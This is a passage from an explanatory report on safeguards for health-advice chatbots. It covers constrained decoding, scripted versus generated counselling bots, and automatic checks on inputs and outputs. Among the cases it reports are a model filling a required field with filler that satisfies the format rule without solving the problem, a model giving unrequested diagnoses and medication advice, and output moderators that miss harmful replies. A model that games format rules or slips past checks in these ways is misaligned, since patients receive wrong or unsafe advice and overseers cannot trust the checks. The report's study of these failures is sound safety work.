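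Several methods approximate it. ASAp, which Park and colleagues published in 2024, finds invalid endings by trial and error. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp records each invalid sequence it samples, subtracts that sequence's probability and samples again, so it becomes slow when many different errors are possible. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes a different sampling method. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes training the model with the mask on and rewarding it for the quality of whole outputs.

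A service with a few hundred approved replies can avoid all this by scoring whole replies. For each one, the software multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the reply's tokens, then divides the result by the sum of the results for all the replies. Since the text is already written, the model can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

One weakness of whole-reply scores is that they depend on wording. If a clinician changes "Call an ambulance now" to "Please phone for an ambulance without delay", the advice is the same but the new sentence may be hundreds of times less probable. Long replies also score lower than short ones because each extra token multiplies the score by another probability below 1. The scores may therefore favour a short, ordinary sentence over the right one, even when they accurately reflect the model's probabilities.

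Single-token labels, such as individual letters, avoid both problems. Each choice is complete after one step, so there is no improbable ending to ignore, and masking gives the same result as restricting the model's own probabilities to the allowed labels. A label such as R17 may take several tokens, so some distortion can return. Removing the distortion restores the model's original probabilities, but these may still favour the wrong label for the message.

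### Valid form and correct content

A mask can ensure that an answer has the required form, but the model still determines the content wherever the rule doesn't limit it. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and can run on cheap hardware. Developers like such models for privacy because users' messages don't have to leave the device.

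Ray gave the model 200 requests to turn into calendar entries in JSON. Every entry was valid, both with masking and when the format was specified only in the prompt, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with masking. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the masked output had the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which any calendar program would have accepted.

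Of the 104 masked entries that were wrong, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. Because nearly all the errors were in one field, the cause may be specific to this model and how the software handled durations, so the result is a poor guide to how much accuracy other systems would lose. It is better evidence about monitoring, because a service that checked only whether outputs were valid would have recorded a perfect score both times.

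The rule required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1. A maximum of 60 would have blocked 180 but allowed 45. Similarly, a mask on a dose field could limit content by excluding every amount above the recommended maximum, but it would not ensure that the dose produced suits the user.

*STAGE* shows the same pattern in a task closer to filling in a patient record, where a model reads a text and enters its details in a JSON form. With Qwen3-4B, masking raised the share of outputs that followed the format's rules from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the entries fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. Training the model for the task raised both, to 98.2% and 90.7%.

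In Ray's main experiment, three models with under 2 billion parameters answered questions on arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers without a mask were in broken JSON that a program could not use.

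The bigger change was in the share of outputs that were wrong but valid, which rose from 49.5% without a mask to 88.9% with one. Software can detect broken JSON and send a fallback reply, but a wrong answer in valid JSON triggers no such check. For a health service, this makes the mask a worse tradeoff than the one-point difference suggests.

### Conflicting evidence on accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether the mask itself makes models less accurate. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that it does. They gave competition maths problems to six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The largest solved 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt also described a JSON format, and 47.6% when a mask enforced the format. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points, and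 the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28.

Their explanation is that masking forces the model through improbable text. A model might naturally begin its response with "Ok" or "The", but the mask requires a curly bracket, a quotation mark and a field name. The answer then follows text the model would have been unlikely to write, which affects the answer's probabilities too. When asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, one masked model gave the intermediate value, 2x − 1 = 27, instead of the solution, x = 14.

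To fix this, Reddy and colleagues first let the model write a draft without the mask. It then reads the question and the draft and produces the final output under the mask. With the answer in the text, both the brackets and the right number become more probable, so α rises and the mask has less to change. On school maths problems, the method raised the smallest model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest's from 86.4% to 95.2%. Across all six models and four problem sets, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

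A health service could keep the draft hidden and show users only the constrained output. For the asthma message, the draft might include the fact that a quick-relief inhaler has stopped working, which would make the label for the ambulance reply more probable. But if the draft contains the wrong conclusion, that the user needs a bedtime routine, the second step will turn that mistake into an approved reply. Drafting also adds a delay.

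Lee and colleagues agree that a draft helps, but they attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the prompt. They tested six openly available models on maths, science and logic questions, using the same prompt with and without the mask. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Some losses were larger, such as on maths in JSON, where Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points without the mask and 12.7 with it.

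*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found that heavy formatting instructions reduced performance more than a provider's built-in JSON mode did. On hard maths problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 26 points lower with the instructions than with ordinary prompting, and 9 points lower with the built-in mode, though the 9-point drop was not statistically significant. By contrast, a chapter in Verma (2026), *Inference for Reasoning Models*, is titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request".

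Newer commercial models did better in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But when masking enforced XML, another data format, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfied the rule, instead of working out the answer. Its accuracy showed no such fall with masked JSON, so a mask that works well in one format may fail badly in another.

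*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable account. It proves that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the rule permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same. The proof follows from the formula for whole replies. Each α is at most 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the probability of a permitted answer.

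In the worked example, masking does raise the share of ambulance replies from 27% to 30%, but it also raises the share of inhaler guides from 1% to 50%. The proof doesn't reflect that second increase because it counts every wrong answer the same. A service that used no mask and sent "Sorry, I didn't understand that" whenever the model wrote something off the list would send the ambulance reply 27% of the time, the apology 72% and the inhaler guide 1%. Compared with that service, masking adds 3 points of correct replies and 49 points of wrong ones that look deliberate. Neither result is acceptable for someone having an asthma attack, and restoring the model's own probabilities does far better than both.

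Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and format, the models were at least as accurate with masking as without it. On school maths problems answered in JSON, Gemma2-9B's accuracy rose from 0% to 86.7%. Much of that gain reflects the scoring, which counted a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. Only 0.2% of the model's unmasked outputs had the required format. Qwen3-8B, which reasoned freely before giving its answer in JSON, had a more typical gain, from 89.4% to 91.4%.

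The largest reliable gains came from rules that included a fact about the answer. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B scored 53.6%, and a mask that enforced only the format made no difference. A mask that also required exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. For example, models sometimes found the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", which the four-letter rule prevents. The fact has to be true of every correct answer, as it is here because four names always give four letters. Few such facts hold for every reply a health service might need to give.

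Masking has also helped on tasks where the format is hard to follow. When Reddy and colleagues asked models to translate sentences into strict logical notation, prompting alone produced correct and valid answers at most 1% of the time, compared with 15% to 23% with masking. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a general JSON grammar improved results on a JSON task and that a grammar written for the specific form improved them further. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a well-matched rule helped a small model more than a large one. In Ray's tests, masking made one of the three small models, SmolLM2, more accurate, so it did not make every small model less accurate.

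Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in whether the model could reason before answering. The JSON formats in the tests by Lee and by Nguyen had a field for reasoning before the answer. The example format printed by Reddy and colleagues has only an answer field, as did the format in Ray's main experiment. A mask stops a model from ignoring such a format and reasoning in ordinary text first. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not cover this loss of reasoning because it holds the reasoning fixed.

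A smaller test by Ray supports this explanation. Four small models got 26.8% of answers right with only an answer field, 36.5% with a field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and put the answer into the format afterwards. The test had only 20 questions per type of task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Lack of room to reason also cannot explain the calendar errors, since the model only had to copy the duration from the request.

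The software that runs the model may account for some of the remaining conflict. Verma cites a survey in which one model's score on school maths problems varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same prompts. SmolLM2's accuracy under masking also changed when Ray switched programs. A health service therefore cannot assume a published result will hold on its own system.

### How closely the tests resemble advice

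None of these studies tested advice to patients. Most used problems with one correct answer, and the mask controlled how the model presented that answer, whereas a list of approved replies limits what the answer can be. Choosing among replies also requires less calculation than competition maths and more interpretation of vague messages, so losses on maths problems cannot be used to estimate how many emergencies a masked selector would miss.

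A sentiment test by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer, because it involved classifying people's writing. They prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask banned those two words and allowed ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The best model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, and the others lost between 6 and 9 points. The reviews had not changed, so the loss came from forcing the models to use different words. A health service that makes a model use clinicians' wording does something similar, but it can at least list that wording in the prompt, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept the instruction to use the banned words.

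Reddy and colleagues also had models write short summaries, which, like advice, can have many acceptable versions. A language model acting as judge preferred the summaries based on a free draft about 80% of the time. The judge assessed overall quality, faithfulness and coverage, but not whether a reader would act on the summary safely.

### A list without "none of these"

With masking, the model always picks something from the list, even when nothing on it fits. Suppose a parent tells the asthma service, "my son has swallowed a coin". The mask has no label for other problems and allows only four: A for the ambulance reply, B for inhaler technique, C for sleep tips and D for booking an asthma review.

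Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.0002, B and C 0.0001 each, and D 0.0006. The other 99.9% is on tokens that the mask blocks, such as the first words of a sentence about swallowed objects. α is therefore 0.001, and rescaling gives A 20%, B and C 10% each, and D 60%. The parent will most likely receive instructions for booking an asthma review.

The rescaled 60% also looks the same as the 60% that the model might give D for someone who does want a review, because dividing by α removes the evidence that all four labels were a bad fit. The proof that masking does no harm does not apply here, because it holds only if the list contains the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a rule excludes every correct answer, the chance of producing one is zero.

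If the prompt also describes a label E for "none of these", and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, E has 99.8% after rescaling. The service then sends a fallback reply that tells the parent where to get urgent help. The other four labels are as improbable as they were before rescaling in the first example, but the model can now output a label that means none of them fits.

A service can also record α before rescaling and send the fallback reply when α is very low. This would have caught the message about the coin even without label E. But α can be low just because the model was about to write "The best option is A" and the mask required the bare letter. A draft or clearer instructions should make these false alarms rarer, but the designers must still set the threshold by testing it on real messages. They also need access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider gives.

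The same problem affects forms. Suppose the model has to fill in a field called "breathing" with either "normal" or "difficult", and the user has written only "can't really sleep". The message does not mention breathing, but the mask allows only those two words. If the model enters "normal", the next part of the script may skip the question about breathing, as if the user had already answered it. With "not stated" as a third option, the model can mark the information as missing, and the script can then ask for it.

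## Letting the model write parts of a scripted conversation

Some designers make a scripted chatbot less stiff by keeping the script but letting the model write part of the text. They can then no longer guarantee that every reply belongs to the approved set A. Ordinary code can still enforce some things, such as the order of the steps, but the model may not follow instructions that appear only in the prompt.

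### How much the model writes

| Design | What the model writes | What code can enforce | What a prompt can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A new version of an approved reply | Which reply the model rewords, and when | The same meaning |
| Filling a slot | One part of a reply, such as a response to what the user just said | The exact text around the slot and the order of steps | An accurate and suitable sentence |
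| Script-aligned generation | Whole replies, with an expert's script as the guide | The current step, if separate software tracks it | Replies that follow the script |
| Strategy-aligned generation | Whole replies of a chosen type, such as a question or advice | The list of types | A reply that fits the type and suits the user |

In a reply with a slot, the model writes one sentence and the code adds approved text word for word. The service can guarantee that the user sees the approved text, although the model's sentence could say anything. In a reworded reply, the approved sentence goes into the prompt, and the user sees only the model's version. Rewording leaves the model less to decide than slot-filling does, but its guarantee is weaker because the user may never see an approved sentence. Rasa's optional rewording feature has this weakness.

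### Generated replies between fixed steps

Reflections are well suited to a slot. They come from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The counsellor restates what the client has said, sometimes linking it to an earlier remark. If a smoker says that cigarettes calm him after work, the counsellor might answer, "Smoking is how you leave the day behind." A scriptwriter cannot write that reply in advance because it depends on what the smoker says.

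In 2023, Brown and colleagues published MIBot v5.2, a chatbot for smokers that combined scripted questions with generated reflections. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot significantly changed smokers' readiness to quit, but that the script kept the conversation from flowing naturally.

Other systems switch between scripted and model-written dialogue from one activity to the next. *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)* (Vinay, Uetova and colleagues, 2025) describes a talking robot that leads older adults through exercises from cognitive stimulation therapy, a group programme for people with dementia. GRACE begins by asking about topics such as hobbies and siblings, and a language model responds to each answer with a supportive remark or a fun fact. GRACE then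 uses predefined turns for a game of guessing animals from their sounds. A breathing exercise uses stored audio, and the closing advice about staying mentally active is also fixed.

In GRACE's memory exercise, the robot reads out a shopping list of up to five items, and the model instead helps work out which ones the person has repeated back. If the model gets this wrong, GRACE could tell someone they forgot the milk when they had remembered it, even if every sentence GRACE speaks comes from the script.

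The designers chose the switching points in advance, so they can guarantee that the model never writes the breathing instructions. But the switching points do not depend on what the user says. If someone answers the question about siblings with "my brother died last week", the model is still instructed to offer support or a fun fact, and nothing in the script prevents it from choosing the fun fact.

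Vinay and colleagues tested GRACE with 21 healthy German speakers aged 60 or over, none of whom had dementia. Each used it for 10 to 15 minutes in a laboratory. Participants rated it above neutral for ease of use, usefulness and enjoyment, but wanted quicker and more personal responses. The researchers did not compare it with a fully scripted version, so the ratings cannot show whether the generated turns helped.

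Code can also decide at each turn whether generated text is allowed. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) proposes a health counselling chatbot that chooses between approved and generated replies. At each step of the script, a search program picks suitable replies from those approved for that step, and three language models write alternatives. A filter removes generated replies that look harmful, then another model ranks the remaining generated replies together with the approved ones, and the chatbot sends the highest-ranked reply.

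Their rules can also block the generators. At the end of a step, for example, approved replies take priority to smooth the move to the next step. If a designer blocks the generators completely at some step, users are guaranteed to see only approved replies there. At other steps, what users see depends on the filter and the ranking. Başar and colleagues presented this as a design and said that how tightly to constrain the models was a question for experiments.

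### Writing to an expert's script

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compares these designs in the most detail. Fifteen research associates with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote 1,876 lines of dialogue to encourage people to be more active, covering 26 topics such as setting a goal or coping with bad weather. The dialogues drew on motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts.

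In Study 1, 43 adults tried four chatbots in varying order during a 30-minute online session. One was rule-based and followed the script exactly. Of the three that used GPT-4o, one received only the topic and the style of counselling, one had extra training on the scripts (fine-tuning), and one had the script in its prompt.

The prompt in the last version listed every branch of the dialogue for the topic and instructed the model to find the relevant branch, move through it one level at a time and stay strictly within it. If no branch matched the user's message, the model was to "intelligently adapt while staying close" to the script. The model therefore had to choose the branch and follow each step itself, and nothing in the prompt could stop it from jumping to another branch.

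| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Topics completed | Empathy | Fit with motivational interviewing | Motivation to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 100% | 2.53 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o, topic only | 12.6% | 85.7% | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on scripts | 70.2% | 71.4% | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, script in prompt | 96.4% | 97.6% | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

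Participants gave the ratings in the last three columns on a scale from 1 to 5. The version with the script in its prompt scored higher than the rule-based chatbot, with standardised effects (differences relative to the spread of the ratings) of 0.57 for fit with motivational interviewing, 0.52 for empathy, 0.51 for motivation, and 0.40 for both quality of language and engagement. The two did not differ significantly in how relevant the dialogue was, how easy the chatbot was to use, or how strong a working relationship people felt with it.

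The fine-tuned version and GPT-4o without a script each beat the rule-based chatbot only on empathy. The benefit therefore came from one way of using the script and shouldn't be credited to script-aligned generation in general. Participants also provided the ratings for motivational interviewing, judging, for example, whether the chatbot had made them feel hopeful about changing, and no counsellor rated the conversations.

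For a health service, the share of scripted questions asked is the more useful result. The prompt worked well, but the model's share was still 2.4 percentage points lower than the rule-based chatbot's. That gap hardly matters for a question about walking in the rain. But if the same gap applied to "Is it harder to breathe than usual right now?", using the model instead of the rule-based chatbot would mean that about 1 more user in 42 was not asked the question.

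### Choosing a strategy first

Writing 1,876 lines is a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues designed a version that needs fewer. One model predicts from the conversation whether the next reply should be a question, a reflection or advice, and a second model writes the reply. The second model is supposed to find and paraphrase an expert's line for questions and advice, but it writes reflections without one.

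Code could easily enforce the choice among three types, just as it checks a selector's label, but it cannot enforce the paraphrasing. The prompt that Sun and colleagues print for the second model includes the conversation, the chosen strategy and the topic, but not the experts' questions or advice. It requires only that the reply be "strictly aligned" with the strategy, and a reply can meet that requirement and still give bad advice.

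Judged against human counselling, the models often predict the wrong strategy. On one set of annotated transcripts, GPT-4 was right 50.0% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4o 63.6%. On another, where a single turn could combine several strategies, the figures were 33.6% and 47.2%. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because more than one strategy often suits the moment. That is reasonable for a conversation about exercise, but a user whose inhaler has stopped working needs advice, and a reflection such as "It sounds like a frustrating night" would not be an acceptable substitute.

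Some designers let the model write reflections freely because they consider reflections less risky than questions or advice. But even an accurate reflection can do harm. The Tessa user who felt best about her body when she was underweight might read, "You felt most confident when you were very thin." This restates her answer correctly but does not challenge an idea that a programme to prevent eating disorders should question.

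Study 2 tested the new version with 21 people over ten days. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days. For the other five days, one group used the version with the full script in its prompt, and the other used the strategy version. Participants rated the chatbot after each day's conversation, and an app counted their steps.

The strategy version scored 3.70 for empathy, compared with 2.67 for the rule-based chatbot in the same group, an effect of 0.94. Its only other significant advantage was usability, with an effect of 0.78. The full-script version did significantly better than the rule-based chatbot on five measures, with effects between 0.62 and 0.72.

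Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two generative versions on any measure, and the effects were all 0.16 or smaller. This is weak evidence that the versions are equally good, because each group had only about ten people. Their empathy ratings varied by roughly a point, so the study would probably have missed a true difference of half a point.

Motivation rose over five days with all three chatbots. The effect was 0.20 for the rule-based one, 0.67 for the one with the full script and 0.75 for the strategy version. Average daily steps increased with the two generative versions and fell with the rule-based one, but the researchers did not report a statistical test of the step counts.

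The strategy version used 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, or 37.5% of the scripted lines, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the experts' time. The researchers took these lines from complete dialogues that the experts had already written. A team that wrote only the questions and advice might produce worse ones, because it would not have worked out the conversation around them.

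Neither study measured safety. The questionnaires and automatic counts covered conversation quality, how closely the chatbots followed the script and the counselling style, and whether people felt motivated or walked more. The researchers did not count harmful replies or test how the chatbots responded to someone in danger. In Study 1, participants could ask questions outside the script, and one praised the prompted version for answering and then returning to the topic. Returning to the topic could be dangerous if the user's question was the first sign of an emergency. Sun and colleagues warn that a model may respond inappropriately even with a script, and recommend live monitoring and fallback replies for high-risk situations.

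### A counsellor tied to a knowledge graph

A designer can let a language model write the words of a conversation without letting it choose the next step. Yesil Science's *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026) reports on C-Mind, a counselling system that Tao, Fenn and colleagues describe in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes can stand for things such as symptoms and treatments, and whose links show how they are related. C-Mind's graph has 354 nodes and governs what the language model does across eight types of psychotherapy. Engineers can trace each decision back to a node, which they could not do if the model had made the decision.

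In tests on 117 written cases, C-Mind directed 99.1% to care that matched clinical guidelines. It recognised all 18 high-risk cases, but in two of them it did not trigger the stop that prevents the model from generating text. The tests relied heavily on written cases and simulated patients, so C-Mind's performance with real users could be quite different.

The comparison with the same kind of model working alone is more informative about wording. On every turn, the model without the graph gave long, unrequested clinical explanations. It also offered diagnoses and advice on medication. With the graph, the explanations appeared on 9% of turns, and the diagnoses and medication advice disappeared. The remaining 9% suggests that controlling the clinical steps does not fully control what the model writes at each one.

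A system can use a graph without code that forces the model to follow it. *SAGE* (Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph that connects the course of a conversation to a list of psychologically meaningful terms. Its software turns information from the graph into soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that the model processes alongside the text. Like ordinary prompts, these influence the model without binding it. The system makes recommendations to human crisis counsellors, who can ignore bad ones, but users would lack that protection if they received the same text directly.

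### From a scripted to a fully generated smoking counsellor

The 2025 version of MIBot has no scripted questions. Ali and colleagues put all the guidance into one long prompt for GPT-4o, which writes every reply. They refined the prompt by generating conversations with a simulated smoker or a colleague playing one, reviewing the transcripts with clinicians and making revisions. Early versions of the chatbot talked too much, made assumptions about how much the person smoked and moved too soon to planning how to quit. In the final prompt, they instruct the model to delay planning until the smoker gives fewer reasons for continuing to smoke. A scripted system could enforce this delay in code, but here the timing depends on how the model interprets the conversation.

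The researchers tested the chatbot on 106 smokers recruited and paid online. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit was on average 1.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's utterances met the standards of motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counsellors. Participants rated its empathy below that of typical human counsellors.

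The confidence result is uncertain because the study had no control group. The researchers also picked these 106 people from a group of 159, mostly because their confidence was low. People with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time even without help, so some of the 1.7-point gain may not be due to the chatbot.

The effect of removing the script is also hard to determine, because Ali and colleagues did not randomly assign smokers to the 2023 and 2025 versions, and the newer chatbot uses a newer language model. If the newer chatbot works better, the reason could be the model, the participants or letting the chatbot write its own questions.

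Because the replies were no longer scripted, a second instance of GPT-4o, called the moderator, checked each one for anything that might harm the smoker, including a suggestion to smoke. If the moderator objected, the system generated a new reply and checked again. The system never needed more than four attempts to produce a reply the moderator accepted, but acceptance doesn't prove that a reply was harmless.

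### When "call" becomes "consider calling"

Suppose the asthma service has approved the sentence "Call an ambulance if your blue inhaler isn't helping", and a model rewords it as "Consider calling an ambulance if your blue inhaler isn't helping". The condition and the action are the same, but the instruction has become a suggestion. Someone reluctant to bother the ambulance service at night could read it as permission to wait.

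The measures in these studies would probably miss the change. The new sentence is fluent and polite, it would still count as covering that part of the script, and its embedding would be close to the original's. An assessment based on motivational interviewing might even score the weaker version higher, since counsellors using that approach try not to be directive. A prompt that asks for this style may lead the model to soften an order even when the user needs one.

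Reading samples can miss rare errors. If a clinician checks 300 independent rewordings and finds no weakened instruction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the 3/n rule. A service that sent the ambulance message 2,000 times a year could therefore send a weakened version to as many as 20 people. The clinician would also have to repeat the check after any change to the model or the prompt.

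Script-aligned generation carries the same risk, because the model writes the whole reply with only an instruction in the prompt to stay close to the script. The strategy version carries it too, since it is meant to paraphrase the experts' advice. A knowledge graph could ensure that the system chooses the ambulance step, but if the model then writes the sentence, it can still write "consider".

With a slot, the model writes a response to the user and code adds the approved instruction word for word, so the model cannot change the instruction itself. However, the model's text can weaken the instruction just as much as rewording it would. For example, the model might write "It sounds like you're managing well tonight" just before the approved sentence "Call an ambulance if your blue inhaler isn't helping." The user may then think the instruction is meant for someone else.

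In an emergency, it is safer for the model to write nothing. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong. When a user's message contains an expression such as "suicidal" or "giving up", the software suspends the generated conversation and displays a fixed screen with crisis hotlines. An asthma service could display its instruction to call an ambulance in the same way. The user would then get exactly the words that the clinicians approved, if the software recognised the emergency.

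Some users will not understand the fixed, approved wording of an emergency message. A model could put it into simpler English or another language, which might save a life. But because there are few emergency messages, clinicians can write and approve simpler and translated versions in advance, all of which keep the instruction to call. The software then only has to choose among them.

Designers must also decide when the model may write again. If the user replies, "Do I really need to ring them?", the model could tell them to "consider" calling, which is the wording the fixed message was meant to prevent. The script therefore needs approved answers to likely follow-up questions, and the software must keep the model off while the user is deciding whether to call.

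## Automatic checks on users' messages and the model's replies

A fixed emergency screen helps only if the software recognises the emergency, so services run input checks on users' messages. They also run output checks on the model's replies, because a model that writes its own sentences may write a harmful one.

Checks on users' messages and on the model's replies can be exact or learned. An exact check uses ordinary code to look for something people can define precisely, such as a banned word or a missing field. A learned check uses a model trained on examples to estimate something harder to define, such as whether a message suggests danger or a reply amounts to medical advice.

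### What exact checks can prove

A service can use code to check each model reply, together with the user's message, and return "pass" or "fail". If the service sends only replies that pass, every reply users receive has the property the code tests for, however strange the message is. But the check guarantees only the literal property. For example, a ban on the word "overdose" blocks "In case of overdose, call for help" but allows "Take ten tablets at once".

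An exact check can also require a reply to include particular text. For example, the asthma service could require any reply to a message containing "inhaler" to include the approved sentence about calling an ambulance. Masking could enforce some such rules during generation, but an output check also works when the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. The check confirms that the sentence is present, but the model can still add that the user is probably fine. The rule also isn't triggered if the user writes "puffer" instead of "inhaler".

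Matching drug names against a list is a more ambitious exact check. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested one on reports of suspected side effects sent to the drug company GSK. A language model turned Japanese reports into English accounts for safety staff. If it invented a drug name, staff could investigate the wrong medicine. The researchers treat an invented drug name as a "never event", hospitals' term for errors that proper safeguards should always prevent.

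Their software searches both texts for names in a drug dictionary. If D(t) is the set of drugs it finds in text t, the translation passes only when

D(Japanese report) = D(English translation)

The dictionary links brand names to generic ones, so a report can use one and its translation the other. If there is any mismatch, the report is taken out of normal processing to be corrected.

Experts had marked the errors in 210 translations. In a small random sample of 20 of these, the check flagged every drug name that the experts considered invented. But the translations had many other faults. The experts found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in about 60% of the 210 and judged only 35% clinically accurate.

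The check can miss misspelled names because they aren't in the dictionary. If the translation spells a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another, the two sets still match. They would also match if the model swapped two drugs, for example by saying that a patient who stopped aspirin and started warfarin had done the reverse.

Hakim and colleagues also applied the method to the names of side effects, but it worked less well. Many terms had no match even in translations written by people, perhaps because descriptions of side effects contain more ordinary words. A chatbot for patients would have this problem constantly, since few people use dictionary terms to describe their symptoms.

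Amazon Pharmacy built exact checks into MEDIC, a system that writes the directions on medicine labels (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*). A small language model picks out the parts of a prescriber's note, such as the dose and how often to take it, and code assembles them into a sentence. The code stops if a part conflicts with the pharmacy's medicine catalogue or has two values, or if an essential part such as the frequency is missing. In those cases, a technician writes the direction without a suggestion from MEDIC.

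The researchers compared MEDIC with a model that they had trained on 1.5 million past directions and that always produced an answer. On 1,200 prescriptions, the other model made about 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC. But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC gave an answer, the other model made 0.58 times as many. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it stopped on difficult cases that the other model answered incorrectly.

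When Amazon used MEDIC in its pharmacy, the number of directions that pharmacists had to send back for correction fell by 33%. This was a before-and-after comparison with an older system, so other changes may have contributed. Pharmacists still checked the directions before they reached patients.

These checks work well partly because the software can compare the output with a reliable reference, either the original report or the medicine catalogue. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, likewise suggests that narrow tasks with a structured reference may be more practical to deploy than open-ended reasoning about drug safety. An advice chatbot often has no such reference. The message "blue inhaler isn't doing much" does not contain the correct reply, so code cannot verify the model's answer by comparing the two.

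### What learned checks can prove

A typical learned check is a classifier that scores each text, and any text scoring above a threshold fails. Another option is to prompt a second language model to judge the text, as with the moderator that reviewed each reply from the fully generative MIBot. Both can recognise wordings that nobody put on a list, such as "puffer's useless tonight".

The code can guarantee that every reply it sends scored below the classifier's threshold, but a low score is only evidence that a reply is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the classifier is wrong, which designers can only estimate by testing it.

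Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are emergencies, and an input check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest (these rates are invented). The check catches 95 emergencies, misses 5, and flags 495 messages from people who are not in danger, so only about one alert in six is real. Lowering the threshold might reduce the misses to 1 but raise the false alarms to 1,500. That may be worthwhile if an alert only displays a phone number, but less so if a nurse has to respond to each one.

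Testing for misses also requires many emergency messages. By the 3/n rule, to show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a designer needs to test it on about 300 emergency messages, and it has to catch them all. Routine messages don't count toward this total because they can't show whether the check misses emergencies.

Hakim and colleagues tried two learned checks alongside the drug-name match. One used embeddings to measure how far an incoming document was from the nearest genuine report in the training data. On a mix of genuine reports and 25 unrelated or fake texts, it scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one text of each kind were picked at random, the check would place the unrelated or fake one farther from the training reports about 80% of the time.

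The other check measured the model's uncertainty about each token by its entropy:

H(h) = −Σ_t p(t | h) log p(t | h)

Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. The researchers wanted to use it to highlight uncertain passages for a human reviewer. But the clinically accurate translations had higher average entropy than the inaccurate ones. One explanation they offer is that the model was most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. If so, a service that sent only high-entropy replies for review would be checking the more accurate ones.

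Adding a second learned check helps less if both checks have the same weaknesses. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous replies would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same replies. Shared weaknesses are likely when a model judges replies from another copy of itself. Ready-made tools don't remove the problem. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* compares six toolkits and credits all of them with handling toxic text but none with robustness, which usually means still working when the input is unusual or hostile.

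### After a failed check

When a message or a reply fails a check, the service can block it, generate another reply, have the model correct the first reply, send a prepared reply, or pass the case to a person.

Generating another reply keeps the conversation going, but its safety depends on the message. Let b be the probability that a draft is harmful and μ the probability that the check misses a harmful draft. Suppose the check never rejects a good draft and the drafts are independent. If the software keeps trying until a draft passes, the probability that the user receives a harmful one is

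bμ / (bμ + 1 − b)

The table compares regenerating a failed draft with sending a prepared reply as soon as the first draft fails. It uses a hypothetical check that misses 20% of harmful drafts.

| Message | Harmful drafts | Harmful replies if the software regenerates | Harmful replies if it sends a prepared reply | Users who get the prepared reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
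| Misunderstood by the model | 90% | 64% | 18% | 72% |

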